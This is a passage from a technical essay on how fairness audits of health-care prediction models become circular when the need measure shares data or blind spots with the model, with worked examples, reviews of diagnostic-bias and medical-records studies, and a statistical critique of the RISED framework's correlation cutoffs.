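| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the first row, D is on the list of inputs, but the model gives it no weight, and D does as well as the independent measure. In later rows, the difference between the last two columns grows steadily with the weight on D. The middle model is best because it averages out the errors in both inputs. An auditor who used D would prefer the model in the last row, which is as poor as the one in the first. The independent measure's figures are all too low, but they rank the five models correctly.

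In the second row, dividing 0.69 by √0.5 gives a corrected figure of 0.98, which suggests a nearly perfect score, but the true correlation is 0.78.

In a published audit, Bellibatlu and colleagues report such correlations for three need measures that were also inputs (0.76, 0.72 and 0.83). They attribute part of each correlation to the overlap.

Research on data leakage shows a similar pattern. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) deliberately contaminated the training data of several kinds of model and measured the effect on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data raised AUC by 2.55 percentage points for random forests, which can memorise individual cases, and by 0.65 points for logistic regression, which mostly cannot. Sharma did not test inputs that stand in for the outcome,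 so these figures do not apply to fairness audits, but they support the idea that the damage depends on how much a model can exploit the leaked information.

Deleting D from the model may not solve the problem. Doctors who record a diagnosis often prescribe something for it, so a count of prescriptions repeats much of what is in D, including its errors. Suppose developers drop D and rank people by a prescription count that equals D plus a small random error of variance 0.2. The count still has a correlation of 0.95 with D, but only 0.67 with true need and 0.48 with the independent measure. The within-score gap has the same weakness. If doctors write two prescriptions for every recorded condition in both groups, everyone with six prescriptions has three recorded conditions, so the measured gap is zero even though D is no longer an input.

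Methods such as SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs, can rank the inputs by their importance to the model, but a low rank for D may not show that the overlap is small. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two inputs are strongly correlated and about equally useful, the order in which a single trained model ranks them is close to a coin toss. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed can reverse the order. One remedy is to train many models and average the rankings, but even then, a low rank for D does not show that the overlap is small if a near-copy of D ranks high. Refitting the model without D or its near-copies is a more direct test.

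### Older names for the fault

Doctors and psychologists met this problem long before fairness audits of algorithms existed. Studies of diagnostic tests compare a new test with a *reference standard*, the procedure used to determine who has the disease. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein examined why so many tests had proved worthless after early enthusiasm. They traced part of the trouble to studies in which the test reading and the true diagnosis were not established independently, which could make a test seem better than it was.

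Researchers now call the clearest form of this *incorporation bias*, which occurs when the reference standard includes the result of the test under study. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain that this bias raises both sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative). One of their examples is a study of whether a blood protein, troponin T, predicts serious heart problems. The study counted heart attacks among those problems and used raised troponin to define a heart attack.

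The overlap can also come from a person's judgement. In a study of another blood test, this one for heart failure, two cardiologists decided which patients had the condition. They saw the chest X-rays but not the blood test results. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. As Kohn and colleagues point out, that shows only that the cardiologists relied heavily on heart size.

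A reference standard that is separate from the test can still be wrong sometimes. If its errors are unrelated to the test's, the test looks less accurate than it is. If the two tend to be wrong about the same patients, the test usually looks more accurate than it is. The correlations of 0.50 and 1.00 on either side of the true 0.71 follow the same rule.

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* estimated the effect of one form of the problem, in which the people reading the reference test know the result of the test under study. The diagnostic odds ratio, a summary of how well a test separates sick from healthy people, was 1.3 times as high in those studies as in others. The confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 1.9, so the effect could be negligible or substantial. The effect could well be larger when the test result is part of the definition of the disease,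 because the overlap is more direct.

In personnel testing, the *criterion* is the measure of job success that psychologists use to check whether a hiring test works. The chapter *Criteria of Vocational Success* in the same 1920s manual advises that supervisors rate workers without knowing which tests the psychologist plans to use. Otherwise a supervisor may judge success in the tests rather than in the job.

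In *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but put little effort into constructing the criterion. They divided the criterion's faults into four kinds, and an adapted version of their list still appears in *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists. *Criterion contamination* means the criterion contains something other than success at work, and *criterion deficiency* means it leaves out part of what success involves.

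Contamination is broader than incorporation bias. A salesperson's figures depend partly on the territory, which contaminates them as a measure of ability. If territory is unrelated to test scores, the contamination only adds noise and makes the test look worse. But it makes the test look better if managers give the best territories to people who scored well. When an auditor uses D to check a score built from D, D has both of Brogden and Taylor's faults, because it contains recording errors that are also in the score and omits group B's missing condition.

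Researchers in these older fields worried mainly about overstating a test's accuracy. A fairness audit can also overstate accuracy, as the correlations show, but it compares groups as well. In that comparison, the shared content hides a difference between the groups, so the auditor finds a gap that is too small or has the wrong sign.

### Kidney-disease models

The most detailed recent evidence on overlapping measures comes from models that predict kidney disease. Doctors define chronic kidney disease largely by three measurements: creatinine in the blood, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter (which laboratories usually calculate from creatinine), and albumin in the urine. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, July 2026) reviewed 19 studies that claimed to detect the disease early and counted 15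 that gave the model at least one of these measurements as an input. A model with those inputs can simply relearn the rule that doctors used to make the diagnosis.

The reviewers tested the effect by training four kinds of model with three sets of inputs. The first set excluded the defining measurements and anything close to them. The second included markers strongly related to those measurements, and the third included the measurements themselves.

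| Model | Accuracy without overlap | Accuracy with related markers | Accuracy with defining measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 96.25% | 97.50% | 100% |
| Stacked ensemble | 96.25% | 97.50% | 100% |
| LightGBM | 97.50% | 97.50% | 98.75% |
| AdaBoost | 92.50% | 97.50% | 100% |

All four models had an AUC of 100% when their inputs included the defining measurements. The gains in accuracy look modest because the models already did well without those measurements, and some gains may reflect very few patients. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 1.25 percentage points, which is consistent with a test set of 80 people. If the test set was that size, LightGBM's improvement amounts to one more patient classified correctly.

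The difference between the published studies was much larger. The 14 studies that the reviewers classed as high-leakage reported an average accuracy of 95.48%, against 80.16% for the other five, with a confidence interval for the difference from 6 to 24 points. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because eight of the 14 used the same 400 patients from India and none of the other five did, so part of the difference may come from an easy dataset. One of the five also used albumin in the urine as an input, although the review's abstract describes the group as leakage-free. The controlled test, where the defining measurements added between 1.25 and 7.5 points, is a better guide to the effect of the overlap alone.

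The column for related markers matters most to anyone hoping to fix an overlap by deleting a variable. AdaBoost gained 5 points from those markers. Hossain and colleagues treat a marker as a stand-in if its correlation with a defining measurement is at least 0.85, or if it reflects the same kidney function. They needed the second condition because, in the Indian data, markers such as blood urea and haemoglobin had correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.6 with the defining measurements but together carried much of the same information, which an auditor checking the inputs one at a time would have missed.

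The review is about accuracy and describes an overlap between the inputs and the training outcome. The same overlap would undermine a fairness audit. If a health system used one of these models to offer kidney care and an auditor chose creatinine as the need measure, its correlation with the score would be high and the within-score gap small because the model would already rank people largely by creatinine. Neither the score nor the audit would have a creatinine value for patients who had never been tested.

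Reviewers of prediction models already check whether a model's inputs overlap with its training outcome. PROBAST, a standard tool for finding bias in prediction-model studies, includes the question "Were predictors excluded from the outcome definition?", where *predictors* means the inputs. *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of ocular trauma*, a systematic review of models for eye injuries, is one of many reviews that use it. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, a checklist for research that relies on machine learning, similarly ask researchers to justify every input as legitimate for the task. A fairness auditor has to ask the PROBAST question about the need measure as well. The care-management algorithm's inputs come from last year's claims, which are not part of its training outcome, next year's spending. They would, however, overlap with a need measure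 that counted diagnoses from those same claims.

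## Need measures that share the model's blind spots

An audit can be circular even if its need measure is neither the model's training outcome nor one of its inputs. Suppose a model ranks patients using insurance claims, and the auditor checks it against a disease register that hospital staff compile from the hospital's charts. The model does not use the register. But a patient who cannot get an appointment produces neither a claim nor a chart entry, so the model and the register both miss that patient's illnesses.

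Missing conditions count as negative error in the gap identity, so the measured gap is the true gap minus group B's extra under-recording. Poor access to care increases both the true gap and the under-recording. It lowers group B's scores, so people in group B have to be sicker to reach a given score, and it keeps their illnesses out of the need measure.

Suppose the score is the number of conditions in a person's claims. Group A's claims include all of its conditions, but group B's include only 80%. A score of 4 then means 4 conditions in group A and 5 in group B. If the register is complete for group A, the audit's result depends on what share of group B's conditions the register contains.

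| Share of group B's conditions in the register | On the register, group A | On the register, group B | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

If the claims contain a share p of group B's conditions and the register contains a share q, the measured gap is (q − p) / (1 − p) times the true gap. A register that is as incomplete as the claims shows no gap, and a slightly less complete one makes the model appear to favour group B. The audit can detect the disparity only if the register covers group B better than the model's data do.

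### The causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, one arrow runs from need to the inputs, because ill people see doctors, who send bills. Another runs from need to the need measure, and a third from the inputs to the score. If these were the only arrows, the score and the need measure could agree only because both depend on need.

Access to care affects both the model's inputs and the need measure, so it connects the score to the need measure independently of need. Group membership affects access, and often need too. If two people are equally ill, the one with better access to care will tend to have both a higher score and a higher reading on the need measure.

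Sometimes the score affects the need measure. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* that people already considered high-risk usually get more tests, and correct for this with a statistical model that estimates the hidden stage of a disease. If a high score prompts extra tests, the records of high scorers become more complete, which inflates the need-score correlation. The within-score gap is still correct if the extra tests reduce the average number of missing conditions to the same level in both groups.

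### Two conditions for an independent need measure

An independent need measure meets two conditions. G stands for a person's group.

- Within each group, the measure's errors are unrelated to the score once true need is known: E[C | N, S, G] = E[C | N, G].
- Equally needy people get the same average reading in every group: E[C | N, A] = E[C | N, B].

A measure can meet both conditions without being accurate. If it meets them and detects 80% of health conditions at every level of need, it will show 80% of the true gap, with the right sign.

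Suppose only the first condition fails. Half the people in each group live far from a clinic, and that distance keeps one of their conditions out of both the claims and the register. Group A has 60 people with 3 conditions and 20 with 4, while group B has 20 with 3 and 60 with 4. The score is again the number of conditions in the claims. A person with a score of 3 either lives near a clinic and has 3 conditions or lives far away and has 4. Group A has 30 people of the first kind and 10 of the second, while group B has 10 of the first and 30 of the second.

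| People with a score of 3 | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average need | 3.25 | 3.75 | 0.50 |
| Register that misses the same conditions as the claims | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Register that misses one condition in a random half of people | 2.75 | 3.25 | 0.50 |

Both registers miss an average of half a condition per person at every level of need, in both groups, so both meet the second condition. The first register hides the gap because its errors have the same cause as the errors in the score.

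Suppose the auditor replaces the register with a home interview of everyone. The interview has no connection to clinics or claims, so it meets the first condition. But people in group B understate their illness by half a health condition on average, as can happen when groups answer disability questions differently. At a score of 3, the interview gives 3.25 for both groups, and the auditor again finds no gap.

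This second kind of error is less serious. The interview lowers the measured gap by 0.5 for every model, so an auditor can still use it to measure the difference between two models' gaps correctly. An error that breaks the first condition varies from model to model, so it can make the comparison wrong as well.

Both conditions fail when poor access is more common in one group. The auditor cannot test either condition with the audit data, because both involve N.

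### What "upstream" means

Bellibatlu and colleagues advise auditors to choose a measurement that is "upstream or orthogonal to the feature pipeline" (the steps that turn raw records into the model's inputs). "Upstream" is ambiguous because it can describe a cause of something else, as in a causal diagram, or a record created at an earlier stage of processing, as in a data system.

Need is normally upstream of the model's inputs, because illness leads to visits, prescriptions and bills, though some inputs, such as age, are causes of illness. If need had no causal connection to the inputs, no model could predict it, so being upstream cannot be the fault in a need measure. Only the measure's errors should be "orthogonal", or unrelated, to inputs that reflect illness, because a measure that was itself unrelated to them would be of little use as a measure of need.

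A measure can also share the model's blind spots when it comes from upstream in the data system. A doctor may add a diagnosis to a patient's chart before billing staff prepare the claim, but an illness the doctor misses will be missing from both. The model may never use a clinic's questionnaire for new patients, but people who cannot get to the clinic do not fill it in, and they also have few claims. The team behind the diabetes survey tested people's blood whether or not they saw a doctor, so the test avoids both problems even if it came after the claims.

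### How diagnoses depend on contact with care

Researchers cannot compare medical records with true need, but they can look for cases where recorded illness changes and health probably does not. *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices* (Song, Skinner and colleagues, 2010) examined people who moved house while covered by Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly serves older people. The researchers sorted 306 hospital regions into five groups by how much Medicare spent on patients in their last six months of life, a sign of how intensively local doctors and hospitals treat people. They then followed 51,914 people who moved between 2001 and 2003, from two years before the move to three years after, and counted nine serious chronic conditions in their claims.

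Among people who started in the lowest-intensity regions, those who stayed at that level and those who moved to a higher one had similar records before the move, averaging 0.59 and 0.55 conditions respectively. Recorded conditions then rose by 62% among those who stayed at the lowest level and by 101% among those who moved up, while laboratory tests rose by 24% and 74%.

Medicare also calculates a risk score from people's diagnoses and uses it to set payments to private insurance plans. Each step up in regional intensity added 5.9% to this score. By the end of the study, people who had moved to the highest-intensity regions had scores 19% higher than people who had moved to the lowest. Yet people who moved up and people who moved down had the same relative risk of death one year after the move, and their survival at three years showed no sign of a difference.

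So the risk score and the number of recorded diagnoses rose together, probably without much change in health. An auditor comparing the two would have seen them agree. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the movers' health might have differed in ways the records did not show, and that some of the new diagnoses might have been wrong. Their main analysis left out people who died within three years of moving, so it covers the healthier movers.

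Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues (2013), in *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment*, looked for the same effect across Medicare, using 2007 claims from 5.15 million people. They treated the number of recorded diagnoses as the product of how much disease people have and how intensively doctors observe them. To measure observation, they used the average number of doctor visits in the last six months of life, based on the previous year's records. This average ranged from 10 to 59 across the 306 regions.

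Visit rates explained none of the regional variation in death rates after adjustment for age, sex and race, but they explained 46% to 53% of the variation in recorded illness, depending on the index. The fifth of regions with the fewest visits had 51.0 deaths per 1,000 people, and the fifth with the most had 50.0. When the researchers also adjusted for recorded illness, as is standard in comparisons of health care, the rates became 56.3 and 46.4. This adjustment treated people in high-visit regions as sicker than they probably were, which made their survival look better.

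The researchers then removed the part of recorded illness that visit rates could predict. The difference in death rates between the two sets of regions nearly disappeared, and the corrected indices explained 21% to 24% of the regional variation in deaths, up from 10% to 12%.

The weak point is using death rates to indicate illness. If the extra visits kept sick people alive, high-visit regions could have more illness but the same death rate. The study of movers is better evidence because it compares people whose records were similar at the start, but it also relies on death rates to argue that their health stayed similar. Both studies use Medicare claims and share an author, John Wennberg, so they are not fully independent.

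Dragan, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices*, used a different group of patients to study how billing incentives could affect the diagnoses hospitals record. Private insurers in New York pay hospitals much more than Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. A hospital with many privately insured patients therefore gains more from buying software and training staff to record every diagnosis, and it may apply the same habits to everyone. The researchers compared each patient's records at different hospitals, using 1.6 million admissions of 359,311 Medicaid patients between 2010 and 2014.

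The same patient had about one more diagnosis on file at a hospital where 40% of patients had private insurance than at one where 10% did, compared with an average of 9.6 diagnoses per admission. Patients who moved from the quarter of hospitals with the fewest privately insured patients to the quarter with the most gained 1.37 diagnoses relative to patients who changed hospitals within the lowest quarter. Patients who moved the other way lost 1.67, which worsening health cannot explain.

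The effect was larger among people with strokes and heart attacks, who seldom have time to choose a hospital, which is evidence against the explanation that sicker patients choose better-equipped hospitals. A higher share of private patients also made Medicaid patients' files more likely to list conditions that earlier research had found easy to overcode, such as depression or neuropathy, but made no difference for conditions like epilepsy and multiple sclerosis. This pattern suggests that coding habits, more than health, produced the extra diagnoses, although some may be real illnesses that other hospitals did not record.

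These habits affect racial groups differently. Going by the patient numbers Dragan and colleagues report, about half of Black patients' admissions were to the quarter of hospitals with the fewest privately insured patients, compared with 22% of White patients'. An audit based on hospital diagnoses could therefore have different average errors for Black and White patients, even though all of them have Medicaid. If the model uses claims from the same hospitals, its scores will contain much of the same error.

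### How much illness is missing from the records

The national health survey's blood tests let researchers directly measure how many people have undiagnosed diabetes. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance.

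Suppose those percentages hold at every score, and that 20% of people with a certain score have diabetes, whether or not they have insurance. The records will show diabetes in 16.8% of the insured people and 14.2% of the uninsured. An auditor would conclude that the uninsured are healthier at that score. The true rate among the uninsured would have to reach 23.7% before the two groups looked equal in the records.

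Mikhaeil and colleagues took the estimate from *Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults* (2022), which analysed data from 30,492 adults surveyed between 1988 and 2020. The share of undiagnosed cases depends heavily on the definition of diabetes. In the latest period, 9.5% of all cases were undiagnosed when the definition required abnormal results on two different blood tests. When one abnormal result was enough, the figure was 17.8% after adjusting for normal variation in a person's readings. The proportion was highest among Asian Americans and people without access to health care, ranging from 23% to 61%.

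More recent figures show that the problem persists. Gwira, Fryar and Gu (2024), in *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults*, report that 15.8% of American adults had diabetes between August 2021 and August 2023, and that 4.5% had it without a diagnosis, which is more than a quarter of all cases. *Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023* found that diagnosed diabetes rose from 6.5% to 10.8% of adults over two decades, while undiagnosed diabetes stayed at just over 4%.

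The missing cases may also differ from the recorded ones. Mikhaeil and colleagues assume in their model that an uninsured person needs more severe symptoms than an insured person to get a diagnosis. If they are right, uninsured people diagnosed with diabetes are sicker on average than insured people with the same diagnosis. A count of diagnoses would then understate both how many uninsured people are ill and how ill the diagnosed ones are.

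Adding insurance status as an input also made the researchers' model worse at predicting actual diabetes when they trained it on doctors' diagnoses. The model learned that uninsured people have fewer diagnoses, so it predicted lower risks for them.

### Group differences in other records

Diabetes is unusual because researchers can give everyone in a survey a blood test for it. For most conditions, they can see that records differ between groups but have trouble finding out why.

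*Variability in the Diagnosis and Treatment of Interstitial Cystitis/Bladder Pain Syndrome* (2025) suggests that this painful bladder condition is under-recorded among racial and ethnic minorities. In an online survey of more than 1,600 people with the condition, minority respondents were less likely than White respondents to have a formal diagnosis, even after adjustment for social and clinical differences. The survey reached people with no diagnosis, whom a study of medical records would have missed. But online volunteers may not be typical of people with the condition, and the only evidence that the undiagnosed respondents have it is their own reports.

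Other records contain more entries for minority patients. Doctors can note social problems, such as a lack of housing, with billing codes called Z-codes. *Analyzing pediatric department documentation of patient social needs with ICD-10 Z-codes* (2026) found more of these codes in the files of non-White and Hispanic children. The researchers could not tell whether the families had more problems or staff were quicker to ask them about problems or write the answers down. If staff behavior explains the difference, an auditor who uses the codes to measure need could report a disadvantage to minority children that does not exist.

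An auditor who distrusts billing codes might turn to doctors' and nurses' notes, which software can now search for symptoms. *Extracting Signs and Symptoms of Hypertensive Disorders in Pregnancy from Clinical Notes* (2026) searched the notes from 17,775 pregnancies for signs of dangerously high blood pressure. The notes mentioned at least one type of sign for 46.3% of Black patients, 43.8% of Hispanic patients and 38.1% of White patients. Of the patients whose notes mentioned all four types, 83.9% had a diagnosis code for a hypertensive disorder, compared with 12.3% of those whose notes mentioned none.

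One would expect agreement this close if the notes describe real illness. It would also occur if some patients got more attention from staff, who then wrote fuller notes and entered more codes. The notes are therefore not an independent check on a model that uses the codes.

Asking everyone the same question does not guarantee equal records either. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States who reported whether a parent or sibling had ever had colorectal cancer. A family history of the disease normally raises a person's own risk.

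| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Did not know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within 10 years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds of cancer with a reported family history, relative to no reported history | 0.98 | 1.74 |

Black participants reported less family history although they developed slightly more cancer. A reported history raised White participants' odds of cancer by about three-quarters, after adjustment for age, but made no detectable difference for Black participants. Most likely, many Black participants had affected relatives they did not know about, perhaps because nobody had diagnosed the relatives or told the family. An auditor who used family history to measure the need for cancer screening would therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients. Although everyone answered the same question, the answers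 are less complete for one group, so they fail the second condition for an independent need measure.

Missed cancers among Black participants could also have weakened the link. Zink and colleagues repeated the analysis with other definitions of cancer and family history, and separately added education, income and insurance status. The results were similar.

They also tried to fix this by adding each person's race to the model, so that it could give family history less weight for Black patients. Among the half of people with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Accuracy barely changed, with AUC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611, but the predicted risks matched actual cancer rates better in both groups. In the care-management data, by contrast, adding race to a model that predicted spending had widened the gap in illness. The cancer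 model had a better training outcome because it combined follow-up surveys, state cancer registries and death records, none of which depended on what people knew about their relatives.

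## A published rule for choosing need measures, tested on seven datasets

RISED, the testing framework from Bellibatlu and colleagues, includes an equity test and a rule for choosing the need measure used in it. The researchers ran the test on seven health datasets. Each time, the need measure was either the model's training outcome or a variable drawn from its inputs, so none of the seven runs followed the rule. They disclose this, and their results are useful examples of the numbers a circular audit can produce.

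Equity is one of five parts of the framework. The other four examine whether predictions stay the same when hospitals encode the same facts differently, whether accuracy differs between groups, how many people are classified differently when the threshold changes, and whether the software is fast and its explanations consistent.

### The rule and its cutoffs

Under the rule, a need measure should describe clinical need rather than use of services, and it should be independent of the training outcome. It should also be "upstream or orthogonal" to the data that feed the model, which in practice means that the model does not use the measure.

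These conditions exclude spending, the training outcome and the inputs, but they would allow the disease register from the previous section, which can omit illnesses that are also missing from the claims.

After choosing a need measure, the auditor computes two statistics. The need-score correlation should be at least 0.70. The group need gap, a group's average score minus its average on the need measure, should be between -0.10 and 0.10 for every group. Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a negative gap as the most dangerous clinically, because it means the model underestimates that group's need. They took 0.70 from conventional labels for the strength of a correlation, and they advise users to recalibrate all the cutoffs for their own setting.

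When the researchers saw that the result could change with the need measure, they made equity a "diagnostic" and left it out of the overall verdict, so a model can't pass or fail on either statistic. A hospital with a low correlation, or with conflicting results from two measures, is supposed to obtain an outside measure and rerun the test. The software also warns users who supply the training outcome as the need measure.

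This is a sensible precaution, since a pass on a circular measure would be worse than no verdict. But a model can then pass all the binding tests when nobody has valid evidence about need. Conflicting results are a good reason to look for another measure, but one may still be needed when the results match, because two circular measures can agree.

### Results on the seven datasets

One dataset contains 10,000 synthetic patients. Two are older medical datasets, of which one covers 303 heart patients and the other covers 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes. The other four come from American health surveys: two years of the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), one round of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which includes laboratory tests, and one year of the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS).

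The table gives the need-score correlation, first with the training outcome as the need measure and then with the substitute the researchers chose.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Correlation with training outcome | Correlation with substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | An invented adverse event | 0.732 | 0.599 |
| Heart patients, 1989 | Heart disease | 0.633 | −0.383 |
| Hospital diabetes records, 1999–2008 | Readmission within 30 days | 0.149 | 0.762 |
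| NHIS 2024 | Coronary heart disease or heart attack | 0.307 | 0.505 |
| NHIS 2023 | Diabetes | 0.370 | 0.724 |
| NHANES 2021–2023 | Diabetes | 0.541 | 0.826 |
| BRFSS 2024 | Coronary heart disease or heart attack | 0.378 | 0.409 |

For the synthetic patients, the substitute was the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a weighted count of serious illnesses. The model used both the index and the illnesses that make it up, and Bellibatlu and colleagues call the index only "less circular" than the training outcome. For the hospital diabetes records, they used the number of earlier inpatient stays, which they describe as "mechanically correlated with the score" because it is an input. They used a rating of general health for NHIS 2024 and cholesterol for the heart patients. The substitutes in the other three surveys also came from the model's inputs.

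The negative figure for cholesterol would mean that the model gives higher scores to people with lower cholesterol. The researchers attribute this to older patients taking cholesterol-lowering drugs, and present it as a warning about unsuitable need measures. The figure was calculated from 61 test patients, and its 95% confidence interval is about −0.58 to −0.14 by a standard approximation.

They conclude that the equity result depends on the need measure in all seven datasets, although whether the model passes the 0.70 cutoff changes in only four. The synthetic model passes with the training outcome but fails with the substitute. The models for the hospital diabetes records, NHIS 2023 and NHANES pass only with the substitute, and the other three fail with both measures. Every pass on real patients therefore came from comparing a score with one of its own inputs.

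The synthetic data could have provided a stronger test. In a simulation, researchers can set how ill each person is, hide some of the illness from the records, and see which need measures still match the true level of illness. This simulation calculated the training outcome from the inputs plus random noise, so it had no separate true need to compare the measures against.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran the framework on two datasets from outside medicine, one for predicting credit outcomes and one for predicting income. They report the same pattern of failures, which supports their view that the framework's tests other than the equity test apply widely. The meaning of an equity test is less clear for these datasets. The income dataset does not come with a programme that responds to a need, so an auditor would first have to choose one.

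These results are from the version that Bellibatlu and colleagues published on 30 May 2026. It tests MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of American emergency department records, only in a trial run on the demonstration subset. The researchers say their most important next step is a full evaluation on those records.

### What the training-outcome correlations measure

The figures for the training outcome contain no information about need. All seven outcomes are yes/no, and for a yes/no outcome the rank correlation follows from the AUC and the *prevalence* p (the share of people with the outcome), neither of which is related to need.

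Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. Here, a person's rank on the score is the share of people who score lower. If there are no ties, these ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their standard deviation is √(1/12). The outcome has only two values, so ranking people by it gives the same correlation as coding it 0 or 1. The standard deviation of the coded outcome is √(p(1 − p)).

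The covariance between the ranks and the outcome is p(1 − p) times the difference in average rank between people with the outcome and people without it. A person with the outcome scores higher than half of the others who have it, on average, and higher than a share of those without it equal to the AUC. The two average ranks are therefore

- with the outcome: p/2 + (1 − p) × AUC
- without the outcome: p × (1 − AUC) + (1 − p)/2

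The difference simplifies to AUC − 1/2. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

need-score correlation = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUC − 1).

In NHIS 2023, 11.2% of people had diabetes and the AUC was 0.839. The square root in the formula is then 0.546 and the second factor is 0.678. Their product is 0.370, which matches the published figure. The formula works equally well for the other datasets with a known prevalence.

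| Dataset | Prevalence | AUC | Highest possible correlation | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 30.0% | 0.961 | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| NHIS 2024 | 7.5% | 0.836 | 0.456 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| NHIS 2023 | 11.2% | 0.839 | 0.546 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| NHANES 2021–2023 | 13.1% | 0.964 | 0.584 | 0.542 | 0.541 |
| BRFSS 2024 | 21.1% | 0.767 | 0.707 | 0.377 | 0.378 |

The differences of 0.001 are small enough to come from rounding or tied scores. For the hospital diabetes records, the AUC of 0.636 and the correlation of 0.149 imply a readmission rate of about 11%.

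An auditor who already knows the AUC and the prevalence therefore learns nothing more from this correlation. The formula also explains why the three kinds of model that Bellibatlu and colleagues trained on the synthetic patients had similar correlations with the training outcome, between 0.722 and 0.734. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.955 and 0.963, and at a prevalence of 30% the formula converts those AUCs to correlations between 0.722 and 0.735. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead took the similarity as confirmation that the dependence on the need measure comes from the data and not from the type of model.

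The correlation can also rank two models in the wrong order. The NHIS 2024 and BRFSS models both predict coronary heart disease or a heart attack. The NHIS model is more accurate, with an AUC of 0.836 against 0.767, but its correlation is lower (0.307 against 0.378) because only 7.5% of the people in the NHIS analysis had the outcome, compared with 21.1% in BRFSS. At the NHIS prevalence, a model with the BRFSS model's AUC would have a correlation of only 0.24.

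Such a large difference in prevalence suggests the BRFSS analysis covered a much sicker or older group. The researchers dropped everyone with a missing answer to any question they used, which left 44,888 of 457,670 people in BRFSS and 9,747 of 32,629 in NHIS 2024. Exclusions on this scale matter for an audit of need because people who rarely see doctors may be less able to answer questions about their diagnoses.

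### A cutoff that perfect models fail

The second factor in the formula cannot exceed 1, so the highest possible correlation is √(3p(1 − p)). A correlation of 0.70 therefore requires p(1 − p) to be at least 0.49/3, or 0.163, which means a prevalence between about 21% and 79%. If 3% of people have the outcome, a model that ranks all of them above everyone else gets a correlation of 0.30.

When the need measure is the training outcome, even a perfect model would fail the cutoff in four of the six real datasets (the hospital diabetes records, both years of NHIS, and NHANES). In BRFSS a perfect model would barely pass, because a model needs an AUC of 0.995 to do so. Only the heart patient dataset, which is split almost evenly between patients with and without the outcome, leaves reasonable room for a model to pass.

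The limit applies to any yes/no need measure, including an independent one. If 10% of people needed a service and an auditor had a perfect record of who they were, no score could have a correlation above 0.52 with that record.

The cutoff has a different problem when the need measure is independent and has many values. Random error in such a measure lowers its correlation with the score. In the earlier example of two equally noisy inputs, the best score would fail for an auditor who followed the rule and used the independent measure (a correlation of 0.58), but pass for one who broke it and used the overlapping measure (0.87). Even a score that matched need exactly would fail if the need measure's reliability were below 0.49.

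### Why the two columns do not isolate circularity

In the hospital diabetes records, the correlation is 0.149 when the need measure is the training outcome and 0.762 when it is an input. Both need measures are circular, so comparing them does not show how much the overlap with an input adds to the correlation.

Part of the difference comes from the number of values each measure can take. People with the same value are tied, and a score that ranks them all separately cannot match the ties. The highest possible rank correlation is √(1 − Σp³), where p is the share of people at each value. For a yes/no outcome, this reduces to the limit above. For a health rating with five equally common answers, the limit is √(1 − 5 × 0.2³) = 0.98. For a count that is zero for two-thirds of people, as a count of hospital stays might be, the correlation cannot exceed 0.84.

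Replacing a rare yes/no outcome with a rating or a count can therefore raise the correlation without any increase in overlap. To gauge this effect, we can divide each training-outcome correlation by its highest possible value, which gives 0.67 for NHIS 2024, 0.93 for NHANES and 0.53 for BRFSS. These adjusted values are higher than the substitutes' published correlations of 0.505, 0.826 and 0.409, whereas the unadjusted ones were lower. The same adjustment would also raise the substitutes' correlations, though by very little for a five-point rating. In the hospital diabetes records, the adjusted training-outcome correlation is 0.27, still far below the substitute's 0.762, so ties do not explain the whole gap there.

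The need measures also describe different things. A heart disease model's predictions should correlate only moderately with general health, because people can feel ill for many other reasons. In the hospital records, it is hard to predict who will return within 30 days, whereas the number of earlier stays is already in the model's input data.

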